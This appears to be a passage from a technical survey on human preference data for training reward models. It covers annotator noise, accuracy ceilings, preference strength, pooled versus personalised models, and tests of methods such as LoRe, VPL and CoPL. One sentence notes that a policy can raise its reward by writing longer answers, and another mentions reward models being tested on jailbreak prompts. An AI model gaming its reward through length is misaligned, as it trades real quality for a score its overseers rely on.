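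Figures for agreement between different people are easier to find for feedback. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 prompts, and over 90% between language models that judged the same pairs. Language models evidently agree with each other more than people do, so an experiment that uses them as simulated users leaves out much of the noise in human feedback.

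Agreement between people is a poor measure of random error, because people also differ in what they want. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) counts a label as noisy if it contradicts a ground truth such as an expert's preference. It cites noise rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on one benchmark. Under that definition, someone who always prefers shorter answers than the expert does produces noisy labels, although a personalised model could predict their choices perfectly.

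Single labels can also be unreliable while their average is stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated the average preferences in each. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about 0.97. Even if single labels from different people correlated at only 0.2, two averages of 100 labels each would correlate at 0.96. Noise therefore does more harm to a personalised model, which has only one person's labels to average, than to a pooled model, which can average across many people.

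### Answers without a settled opinion

Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, 60 choose the short one, and they are all asked again a week later. If everybody repeats their choice, the disagreement is real, and a personalised model could predict all 100 choices. If the split is again 60 to 40 but many people have changed sides, the model could predict much less about each person. Those who switched may have made mistakes, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, or they may never have had a settled opinion. Repeating one question isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but mistakes should occur on any question, while unsettled opinions should depend on what the question is about.

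Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF researchers have neglected the last possibility. They draw on decades of survey research in which people were asked the same political question months apart and, on some issues, gave answers that were close to random. They sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention, and a genuine preference reflects what the person values.

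They propose four checks, each of which asks whether a person's judgments stay the same when they should:

- over time, when the person judges the same item again
- across wordings that mean the same thing
- when the order of presentation changes
- across different items that involve the same value

None of these would detect an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while others take it to mean "informative", because that person's answers are consistent even though they measure a different quality.

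Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks for time and wording to PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items judged by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile with each other, because the paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs. If 80% of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 on average.

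In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of pairs that had already failed the test, not of all PRISM labels. PRISM's participants also usually saw several answers at once, so the score for a greeting may depend on the other answers shown. A change in score doesn't necessarily change which answer is preferred, because the order stays the same if all the scores drop by 20 points.

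The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators. In three pairs, the prompts meant the same thing in different words, yet an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rewording of it at 0. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but in 8% of cases annotators rated the other as more harmful by more than 15 points. These four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 observations. The 17% is therefore a better measure of instability than the overall inconsistency rate of 36%, which includes many cases where a difference was appropriate.

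The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13.19 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's results section reports the 13.19 points as the gap between the two halves, though its summary describes them as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves contributed equally, removing one would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

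Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm ratings towards permissiveness. Part of this relationship may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The more consistent half will therefore tend to include people who rate everything as harmful. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. In their study, the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content, which are both reasons to doubt that carelessness explains everything. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a laboratory can't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of annotator.

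### The accuracy ceiling

Noise limits how high held-out accuracy can go, because even a perfect model will disagree with labels that are themselves mistaken. Suppose each person has a definite preference but gives the opposite label with probability e, independently each time. Two labels from the same person for the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

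A model that knows everyone's true preferences matches a held-out label with probability 1 − e. Solving for this gives

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

The accuracy ceiling is about 89% when repeat agreement is 80%, and about 77% when it is 65%. A reward model with 70% accuracy is 20 points better than chance, which is about 52% of the possible gain with the higher ceiling and about 73% with the lower one. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a ceiling of 80%, with a range of 68% to 87% due to sampling error.

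The formula assumes that people are equally likely to err on every pair. If some pairs are harder than others, the ceiling is lower than the formula gives, though never below the repeat agreement. Suppose people are certain about 60% of pairs and toss a coin for the other 40%. They would repeat their answers 80% of the time, and the best possible model would also be right 80% of the time, rather than the 89% the formula gives. Ghafouri and colleagues' results, and the gap between "much better" and "slightly better", suggest that real data also contain a mix of easier and harder pairs. The estimated ceiling would also be too high if annotators remembered their first answers and repeated them.

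Disagreement between people further lowers the maximum accuracy of a pooled model, to the average share of labels that favour the more popular answer in each pair. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and everyone mislabels 10% of the time. The share of labels for A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. A perfect pooled model would be 66% accurate on this pair and a perfect personalised model would be 90% accurate, so personalisation could add at most 24 points.

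By the same reasoning, agreement between different people determines the highest accuracy a pooled reward model can reach. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement for general instructions, which puts this ceiling between 73% and 84%. A pooled reward model with 70% accuracy on such data would have achieved between 59% and 87% of the possible improvement over chance. Comparing raw accuracies across jokes, films and answers is therefore misleading, since a method can score lower on one dataset only because that dataset has a lower ceiling.

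Errors in training labels do less damage than errors in test labels, because a model can average over many training examples. When Shen and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in four feedback datasets, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Mostly, the models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% while still favouring the right answer. Random flips are the easiest kind of noise to average out. If people mislabel in a consistent direction, for example by choosing the longer answer without reading it, the model will learn that mistake and more data won't correct it.

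### Strength of preference

Choices between two items don't record how strong a preference is, so they can favour a different item than ratings do. Suppose five people rate two jokes on Jester's scale. Three give A a 6 and B a 5, and the other two give A a −5 and B a 7. A wins by three votes to two, but B's average is 5.8 and A's is 1.6. A pooled model fitted to the ratings would favour B, and one fitted to the choices would favour A. One method could therefore do better than another on ratings but worse on feedback, even with the same people and the same tastes.

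The Bradley-Terry model can in principle estimate how strongly people prefer one item to another from how often they choose each, but most feedback datasets contain each comparison only once. Some studies measure preference strength directly. PRISM records scores, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked whether an answer was slightly or much better. Researchers have also looked for signs of preference strength that don't require asking an extra question.

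One such sign is speed, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models this with a standard psychological account of choice, the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. Ignoring the times reduces the model to Bradley-Terry. The paper proves that choices and times together can recover a population's average strength of preference, even if every judge is anonymous and makes only one choice. Choices alone can't do this when people differ. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. The method worked on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later rewards, but the researchers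 did not test it on language-model answers.

A test on real feedback was less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by a sign of how strong each preference is, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences in score. The test used MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of answers. Ranking by response time did not help, possibly because the recorded time included filling in reasons and other ratings. Ranking by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by an insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons.

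Agreement is not quite the same as strength of preference, since four people may all find one answer only slightly better. Agreement may have helped by identifying the pairs with the most reliable labels, but it is expensive to measure because the laboratory pays for four judgments per pair. On Jester, by contrast, every rating includes a measure of strength. A method that relies on that measure would lose its advantage on feedback that records only choices.

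### Cues that reward models can exploit

A reward model is given the text of each answer, while a collaborative filter identifies items only by number, so a reward model can learn that people usually prefer longer answers and nothing more. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) investigated which cues reward models learn from PRISM and Community Alignment.

The researchers trained the same small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. To measure how far the models had memorised a comparison, the researchers took the average probability the models gave to the person's actual choice in the 20 runs that included it and subtracted the average from the five that didn't. They then looked for features of the answers and annotators that predicted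 this difference.

In PRISM, the source of an answer was among the strongest predictors. The opening answers came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to recognise and favour the styles of the language models that people usually preferred. When an answer from a less popular model won, the reward models predicted the choice moderately well if they had trained on that comparison and badly if they hadn't. Similarly, they easily predicted choices of long, compliant answers but had to memorise the cases where someone chose a brief answer or a refusal.

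All the answers to a given prompt in Community Alignment come from one model, so reward models can't use the source as a cue. Instead, they memorised comparisons from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in command of English or choice of topics, and attribute the result to how the dataset was collected. These are associations and don't prove that the models relied on these cues. A reduced version of the analysis with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

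Cues like these can raise held-out accuracy without making the reward model better at measuring quality. If a test set contains answers from the same 21 models as the training set, recognising which model wrote an answer helps on both. During RLHF, every answer the reward model scores comes from a single policy, so the source can't help tell good answers from bad ones. Length still varies, and a policy can earn a higher reward by writing more. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on source models and groups of people left out of the training data. A laboratory comparing methods on feedback data would need such a test to know whether the most accurate method had learned what people prefer or only which chatbot they tend to like.

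## Conditions under which results on ratings would carry over

Collaborative filters and reward models use nearly the same formula, but a reward model has to compute its scores from text. In theory, this difference determines which results on jokes and movies should carry over to language model answers.

### One formula, different unknowns

In its low-rank form, collaborative filtering gives each person u a short list of numbers p_u and each item i a list q_i of the same length. The predicted score is

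score(u, i) = p_u · q_i

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues put a function R of the prompt x and the answer y in place of q_i:

score(u, x, y) = w_u · R(x, y)

R can be a single layer on top of a frozen language model or a small neural network, or training can adjust the language model as well. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* uses the same formula, except that LoRe requires a person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. LoRe therefore needs a separate taste for plain language to represent people who dislike jargon.

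Suppose jokes differ in two respects, wordplay and dark humour. Ana's weights for these are (2, 0), Ben's are (0, 2) and Cleo's are (1, 1). Ana rates a new joke 4 points above her average and Ben rates it 2 points below his. The joke's values for wordplay and dark humour must then be 2 and −1, so the prediction for Cleo is 2 − 1, or 1 point above her average. The model can predict Cleo's rating from the other two without any information about the joke's content. Real ratings are noisy, but the model can average over about 41,000 of them for a Jester joke.

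Suppose that only Ana compares two new answers, and she prefers the first. The first answer probably has more of the one quality she cares about. Ben cares about a different quality, so her choice leaves the prediction for him at 50%. The prediction for Cleo improves only a little. HH and PRISM have one judge per prompt, so nearly all their comparisons are like this. The model can do better only if it detects from the text that these answers resemble others that Ben and Cleo have judged.

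Learning from text requires more data. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) study rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features of the text. With n comparisons, the squared error in the estimated score differences shrinks in proportion to d/n, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. If only k of the features matter, the best rate is k log(d/k)/n. With 4,000 features of which 20 matter, k log(d/k) is about 106, so reaching the same error would take about 1/38 as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The estimator that achieves this rate has to try every set of 20 features, which is impractical, but penalizing the size of the weights comes close to the same rate if the features meet certain conditions.

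Even if people differ in only a few tastes, those tastes may depend on many features of the text. A taste for brevity, for example, might depend on a combination of all 4,000 numbers a language model uses to represent a text. A low-rank method that needs little data on jokes may therefore need much more on a language model's answers, even if the number of tastes is the same.

### More people or more judgments

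*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* proves a bound on how far a preference model's average loss in the data can be from its average loss across all future users. It assumes that developers draw m people at random from those users, that each person judges n pairs drawn from the prompts and answers they would normally see, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. For a model chosen before seeing the data, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

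(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the average variance of the loss across one person's judgments. B is the variance between people in their average loss, which is large if the model suits some people much better than others. Increasing n, the number of judgments per person, reduces only W/n, so the bound levels off above zero. It approaches zero only as m, the number of people, grows.

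The table applies the formula to the five collections, assuming W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 for all of them. These variances are made up for illustration.

| | People | Judgments per person | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | about 1,470 | 0.038 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | about 18 | 0.009 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | about 65 | 0.005 |
| Jester | 73,421 | about 56 | 0.001 |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | about 144 | 0.0007 |

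PRISM has less than a sixth as many judgments as HH, but its bound is less than a quarter as large because its judgments came from more people. A method that is reliable across Jester's 73,421 visitors could be far less reliable with 115 annotators, even if each annotator gave many more judgments.

None of these collections is a random sample of a chat assistant's users, so the bound applies at best to people like those who took part. It also requires future prompts and answers to resemble those in the data, a condition RLHF violates by changing the answers. For a model that developers select by training, g must include the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. The paper's most general limit on that logarithm grows with the product of the number of people, the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers. Even for Jester's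 100 jokes, that product is over 700 million, far more than the number of ratings. The bound becomes useful only when the model has a simplifying structure, such as a small number of tastes.

For a fixed total number of judgments, the bound is smallest when every judgment comes from a different person. Personalisation requires estimating each person's weights, which can't be done from one judgment. The paper treats this estimation as part of running the model, and uses extra judgments that aren't counted in the total but that a laboratory would also have to pay for.

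The same analysis explains why the method that does better on jokes might do worse on answers. If everyone has the same preferences, a personalised model can't beat the best pooled model, and it generally needs more data to do as well because it is more flexible. If people disagree, the best personalised model can be much more accurate than the best pooled model. Which model is more accurate on a given dataset therefore depends on how much people disagree and how much data they supply.

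### When preferring an answer lowers its score

If an annotator prefers answer a to answer b, training on that comparison should raise a's score and lower b's. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) calls a model monotone if it always behaves this way. The paper shows that a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each item is monotone when a mild penalty pulls the scores towards zero. But this model gives every item that nobody has compared a score of exactly zero, so it is no use for new answers.

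A model that computes scores from features can handle new answers, but it may not be monotone. In their example, a has features (1, 0) and b has features (2, 0). Add a third answer c with features (0, 1), and suppose the model starts with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. An annotator prefers a to b, and the model takes one training step of size 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry loss:

| Answer | Features | Score before | Score after |
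|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| b | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Because b has more of the first feature than a, the model can rank a above b only by lowering that feature's weight, from 0.5 to 0.19. This lowers the scores of both answers. The annotator's preferred answer, a, now scores below c, which the annotator never saw.

Whether ranking c above a is a mistake depends on what the feature measures. If it measures length, it is reasonable to infer that the annotator dislikes long answers and would prefer c, which is shorter. If it measures the number of correct facts, and the annotator preferred a for its tone, the model has learned to penalise correct facts.

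With two items, the guarantee returns if the dot product of their feature lists is no larger than the squared length of either:

x_a · x_b ≤ min(|x_a|², |x_b|²)

In the example, the dot product is 2 and the smaller squared length is 1, so the condition fails. It always holds when the two feature vectors have the same Euclidean length, so rescaling the features would be enough for two items.

Larger sets require a stronger condition. Fageot and colleagues prove that this condition holds when every item belongs to exactly one category and its score is the category's score plus an individual score. Films grouped by studio would qualify if each had only one studio. Classifying the same items in two overlapping ways can break the guarantee. Giving the individual scores enough weight restores it for any given set of comparisons, but the model then relies less on shared features and learns less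 about items nobody has judged. In simulations with random features, the guarantee rarely held when items far outnumbered features. A language model's possible answers also far outnumber its features, but its features aren't random.

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove a weaker guarantee for a broad class of models that includes language models. Adding a comparison with a very small weight never reduces the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's. In the example, b's lead over a shrinks from 0.5 to 0.19. The researchers also trained six Llama language models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection of prompts and answers. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. After individual training steps, the preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the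 rejected answer's sometimes rose.

Held-out accuracy on pairs can miss this problem because it depends only on which of two items scores higher. Training a policy also depends on how the preferred answer scores against the many other answers the policy can produce, such as c. A method that gives each joke its own score has a guarantee that may not hold when the method computes scores from text instead, and a good result on Jester would not reveal that loss.

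### What a pooled model recovers when people disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't available to the model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they received or what day it is. They prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks items by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an item to another item. Fitting a model to ratings by least squares instead recovers each item's average rating.

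The Borda count can put an item first even though most people prefer a particular alternative. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. People prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time, so A's Borda count is 0.6. They prefer B to A 40% of the time and to C every time, so B's count is 0.7. The model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. The ranking of answers in RLHF therefore depends on which other answers the language models wrote.

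Annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who favour A falsely rank B last, B's count drops to 0.4 and A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals an item's average percentile in people's own rankings, so a strong preference counts for more than a weak one only if it moves the item past other items. In their example, most users of a college application assistant come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students. An assistant trained on these users' comparisons learns to leave the grants out, even though a minority of students needs them to afford college. Ratings that recorded how much the information mattered could favour including it.

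Researchers can rank the jokes in Jester by their average rating or by their average percentile within each visitor's ratings. They can't compute both rankings from ordinary feedback data, which consists of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't in general reveal which item has the highest average value. The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average are independent across items and follow the same distribution for each item. They may disagree if some answers are divisive and others are bland.

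The criterion annotators used is a known source of hidden context in HH. They judged about half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but a standard reward model doesn't receive the criterion as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The text explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when they trained on the harmlessness half, and only 53% when they trained on both.

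A standard reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time when tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round an assistant's safety training. A model trained only on harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than guessing at which answers were helpful. Jester visitors all had the same task, so a test on jokes could not have revealed this problem.

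### Pairs that people rarely compare

The Borda result assumes that every pair is equally common in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with frequent pairs counting for more. If nearly all the comparisons in the five-person example were between A and B, the model would put A first again. Two laboratories with the same annotators and answers could therefore get different rankings if they paired the answers differently.

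They also say that the Bradley-Terry model can fit the choices exactly if, for a given prompt, knowing which answer won gives no information about which answer it was compared with. Data in which someone produced the better answer by editing the worse one break this condition, and the model may then fit poorly.

Even when the model fits, errors in the estimated scores depend on how well the comparisons link the items. The comparisons form a network in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. If the network splits into groups with no lines between them, the data can't show how an item in one group ranks against an item in another. The Fiedler value, a standard measure of a network's connectivity, is then zero. Comparisons derived from Jester form one dense network, because every visitor rated the same first ten jokes. Feedback data form a separate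 group for each prompt, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt.

A model that reads text can learn across these groups, and its connectivity depends on how the answers in each pair differ. If the model is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is low when some combination of features hardly ever differs between the answers people compare. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that language models rarely offered a traditional answer.

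Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity for four feedback datasets. They trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from another reward model. The table includes the margin, which describes the size of the score gaps between answers, because answers with wider gaps are easier to rank correctly.

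| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity and accuracy. But accuracy for HH was no higher than for PKU-SafeRLHF, despite a slightly larger margin and nearly four times the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to establish how well margin or connectivity predicts accuracy. Still, developers can calculate connectivity before paying for new labels. Calculating it for the text of Jester's jokes would roughly indicate how well the jokes cover the differences between an assistant's answers.

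### Preferences that no single score can fit

Pooled choices can also form cycles, as in the earlier example of three visitors and three jokes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how cycles interact with the features a reward model uses. It splits the model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a model that knows every choice probability, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish answers. The agreement cost comes from choices that the model's scores don't fit, which can include cycles that no scores could fit.

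Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each with probability 2/3. To match these preferences, the Bradley-Terry model would have to score each answer ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the one it beats. Answer 1 would then have to score 2.08 higher than itself, which is impossible. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.057 per comparison higher than if it predicted the true probabilities, entirely because it must fit all three preferences with one set of scores.

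Now suppose the features can't distinguish answer 1 from answer 3. People prefer one of these to answer 2 and prefer answer 2 to the other, so their preferences average to an even split, which the model fits perfectly. The agreement loss is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057. Better features move this loss from embedding to agreement without reducing the total.

Dong and colleagues conclude that too many features can be as harmful as too few, and in their experiments the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number. The increase beyond that number is more likely to come from imperfect fitting, which depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Cycles alone can't cause it, because a reward model can ignore extra features, so adding them never increases its lowest possible loss on the full set of choices.

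### The case for a shared structure

Once the features are fixed, estimating a person's weights from 20 judgments is much the same statistical problem for jokes as for a language model's answers. Lessons about how many judgments are needed, or how to avoid reading too much into a few of them, might carry over even if nothing learned about the jokes themselves does. Jokes and answers wouldn't have to appeal to the same tastes for methods to transfer, as long as the number of tastes and how much people differ in them were similar.

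Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, show that such a structure reduces the data needed from each person, because everyone's judgments can be used to learn the shared features. Their proof assumes that every person's true reward is a weighted sum of the same few features, and that people's weights vary enough to cover every taste. If every annotator had Cleo's equal weights, the model could not learn to separate wordplay from dark humour and would have no basis for predicting Ana's choices. Selecting annotators for agreeing with the researchers, as InstructGPT's developers did, makes such uniform weights more likely.

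Dong and colleagues provide a rare comparison of joke ratings and judgments of chatbot answers. They measured both parts of the excess loss, embedding loss and agreement cost, on Jester, on sushi rankings, and on MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot conversations. In all three, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added features. This is weaker support for transfer than it seems, because their theory predicts falling embedding loss for any dataset and tends to predict rising agreement cost wherever there are cycles, and because two datasets with the same pattern can still favour different methods.

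Higashi's results are a more serious problem for this argument, because they suggest that a few tastes describe Jester's ratings poorly. A test on jokes would underrate methods like LoRe if a few tastes describe people's preferences between language model answers better than they describe joke ratings. If they describe those preferences worse, even a modest gain on jokes would overstate the gain to expect on answers.

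### The conditions and the data

Taken together, these results suggest that success on ratings is most likely to carry over under the following conditions:

- A few tastes explain most of the disagreement between people. Jester appears to meet this condition poorly. MovieLens may come closer, since low-rank models are a standard tool for film ratings. For feedback data, LoRe and Park and colleagues' method assume it.
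- Every item has many judges, or its text reveals what people like about it. Jester's jokes and MovieLens's popular films have many judges. Most feedback data must rely on text, which was not enough to predict ratings of unseen jokes. Community Alignment's shared prompts are a partial exception.
- The data identify many people with varied tastes who resemble the future users. Jester and MovieLens identify plenty of people, but they are visitors who chose to rate jokes or films. PRISM and Community Alignment identify far fewer, and HH identifies none.
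- Preferring an item raises its score. Bradley-Terry models with a separate score for each joke or film guarantee this. Models that score answers from their text generally don't.
- Comparisons and average ratings put items in the same order. Researchers can check this on Jester and, less easily, on MovieLens, where people rated different films. Feedback that records only choices doesn't allow the check, and HH's mixture of two standards makes agreement less likely.
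- One score per item can fit everybody's pooled choices. Comparisons simulated from average ratings on Jester or MovieLens meet this condition by construction, but comparisons derived from each person's ratings may not. Feedback data with one judge per prompt contain too little information to tell.
- The training comparisons cover the differences that will matter in use. Jester meets this condition when the test uses the same jokes as the training. MovieLens covers popular films much better than obscure ones. Feedback data may meet it at first and stop meeting it as the policy's answers change.

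## Rating-based methods tested on language-model comparisons

Researchers have adapted several ideas from recommender systems to comparisons of language-model answers. Their experiments are the closest evidence on whether these methods transfer, but none of them also used the Jester joke ratings or the MovieLens movie ratings. They can therefore show that an idea works on language-model answers, but not that its success on joke or movie ratings would have predicted that result.

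The results depend heavily on who did the judging, and only a few experiments used real people's choices. Some researchers used simulated users, such as reward models. Others defined users by a rule, for example that some always prefer the longer of two summaries and others the shorter.

### What the methods borrow

*LoRe* and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describe each person as a mixture of a few shared tastes, as low-rank collaborative filtering does. *CoPL* uses another recommender method, graph-based collaborative filtering. It builds a network with a point for every user and every answer. Positive links join users to the answers they preferred, and negative links join them to the answers they rejected. *CoPL* gives each point a random list of numbers, then repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring points. After a few rounds, a user's numbers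 also reflect the choices of other people who judged the same answers. Training adjusts the updates so that multiplying a user's list by an answer's list predicts which answer the user prefers in a comparison.

The network can score only the answers it contains, so CoPL passes each user's numbers to a language model that scores new answers. This model has eight small add-on modules, and the user's numbers determine which one it uses. For a new user, CoPL finds existing users who preferred at least one of the same answers and averages their numbers, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the new user's choices.

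*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. The model places people and items in the same space and assumes that people prefer whichever item is closer to their own point. Someone whose ideal summary has 30 words would prefer a 35-word summary to one of 60 or 10 words. A weighted sum with length as its only feature can't represent this taste, because it makes longer summaries either always better or always worse. To reduce the data needed from each person, PAL places each person at a weighted average of a few shared points. Its main results on summaries come from a version that replaces distance with similarity of direction. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

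Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a more general method, VPL, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A neural network uses a few of a person's judgments to estimate a short list of numbers that describes their taste, along with how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input.

### Simulated users

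Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, which contains scores from ten reward models for eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts. They simulated 2,000 users, giving each a random mixture of the ten reward models. For each prompt, a user compared only the two answers that their mixture scored highest and lowest. Half the users supplied 45 comparisons each to train the model. The other half supplied nine each, which LoRe used to estimate only their weights.

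When each user mostly followed a single reward model, a pooled model was 86.4% accurate and LoRe 93.8%. When users were more alike, their accuracies were 93.2% and 96.0%. The task was easy because it compared only the best and worst of eight answers, which helps explain why even the pooled model did so well.

The simulation also favours LoRe. The simulated users combine ten shared scores with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, which is the same structure LoRe assumes for people's tastes. The experiment therefore can't show whether real people's tastes have that structure.

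The main experiment in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* has the same limitation. The researchers measured 13 features of each answer in UltraFeedback, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each feature and preferred the answer that scored higher when these likes and dislikes were combined. The personalised model was not given the features and had to learn its own from the comparisons. Given ten judgments from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices.

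The researchers also tried to personalise an ordinary pooled model by retraining only its final layer on the new user's ten judgments, but it did no better than the unchanged model. Training on everyone's choices together had apparently produced features that didn't capture the differences between users. If this holds for people, a laboratory has to know who made each judgment when it first trains the reward model, because it can't add personalisation at the end. That would rule out HH, which doesn't record this.

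A further test replaced the formulas with reward models. The personalised model learned from all but one of them and then predicted the remaining one's choices from 50 examples. The researchers first removed every comparison on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority. On the remaining comparisons, the personalised model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The researchers conjecture that its advantage would be greater with individual people, because each reward model reflects an average of many people's preferences. But averaging removes inconsistency as well as differences in taste, so data from individuals would contain both.

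### Users built from known attributes

UltraFeedback contains separate scores for each answer's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Poddar and colleagues used these scores to create one user who always prefers the more helpful answer and another who always prefers the more honest one. They then removed the pairs on which the two agreed. A pooled model can't exceed 50% accuracy when two equally common users disagree on every pair. Theirs scored 49.8%, and VPL scored 74.8%.

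*CoPL* used the same two kinds of user but kept the pairs on which they agreed. It also used only eight judgments from each of 10,000 users, on pairs drawn from a set of 25,993, whereas Poddar and colleagues had described each user with answers to a fixed set of at most 100 questions. In *CoPL*'s test, VPL scored 61.1% and the pooled model 61.8%, so VPL lost its 25-point advantage even though what the users valued had not changed. The two tests also used different language models, so the change of users and questions may not explain the whole loss.

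CoPL scored 63.8%, compared with 61.8% for the pooled model. The pooled model was right about 74.5% of the pairs on which the two groups agreed and 49.9% of the pairs on which they disagreed. Together, these figures imply that the groups disagreed on just over half the pairs. With four groups, each favoring a different score, and 16 judgments per user, CoPL's advantage over the pooled model grew from 2 percentage points to 6.

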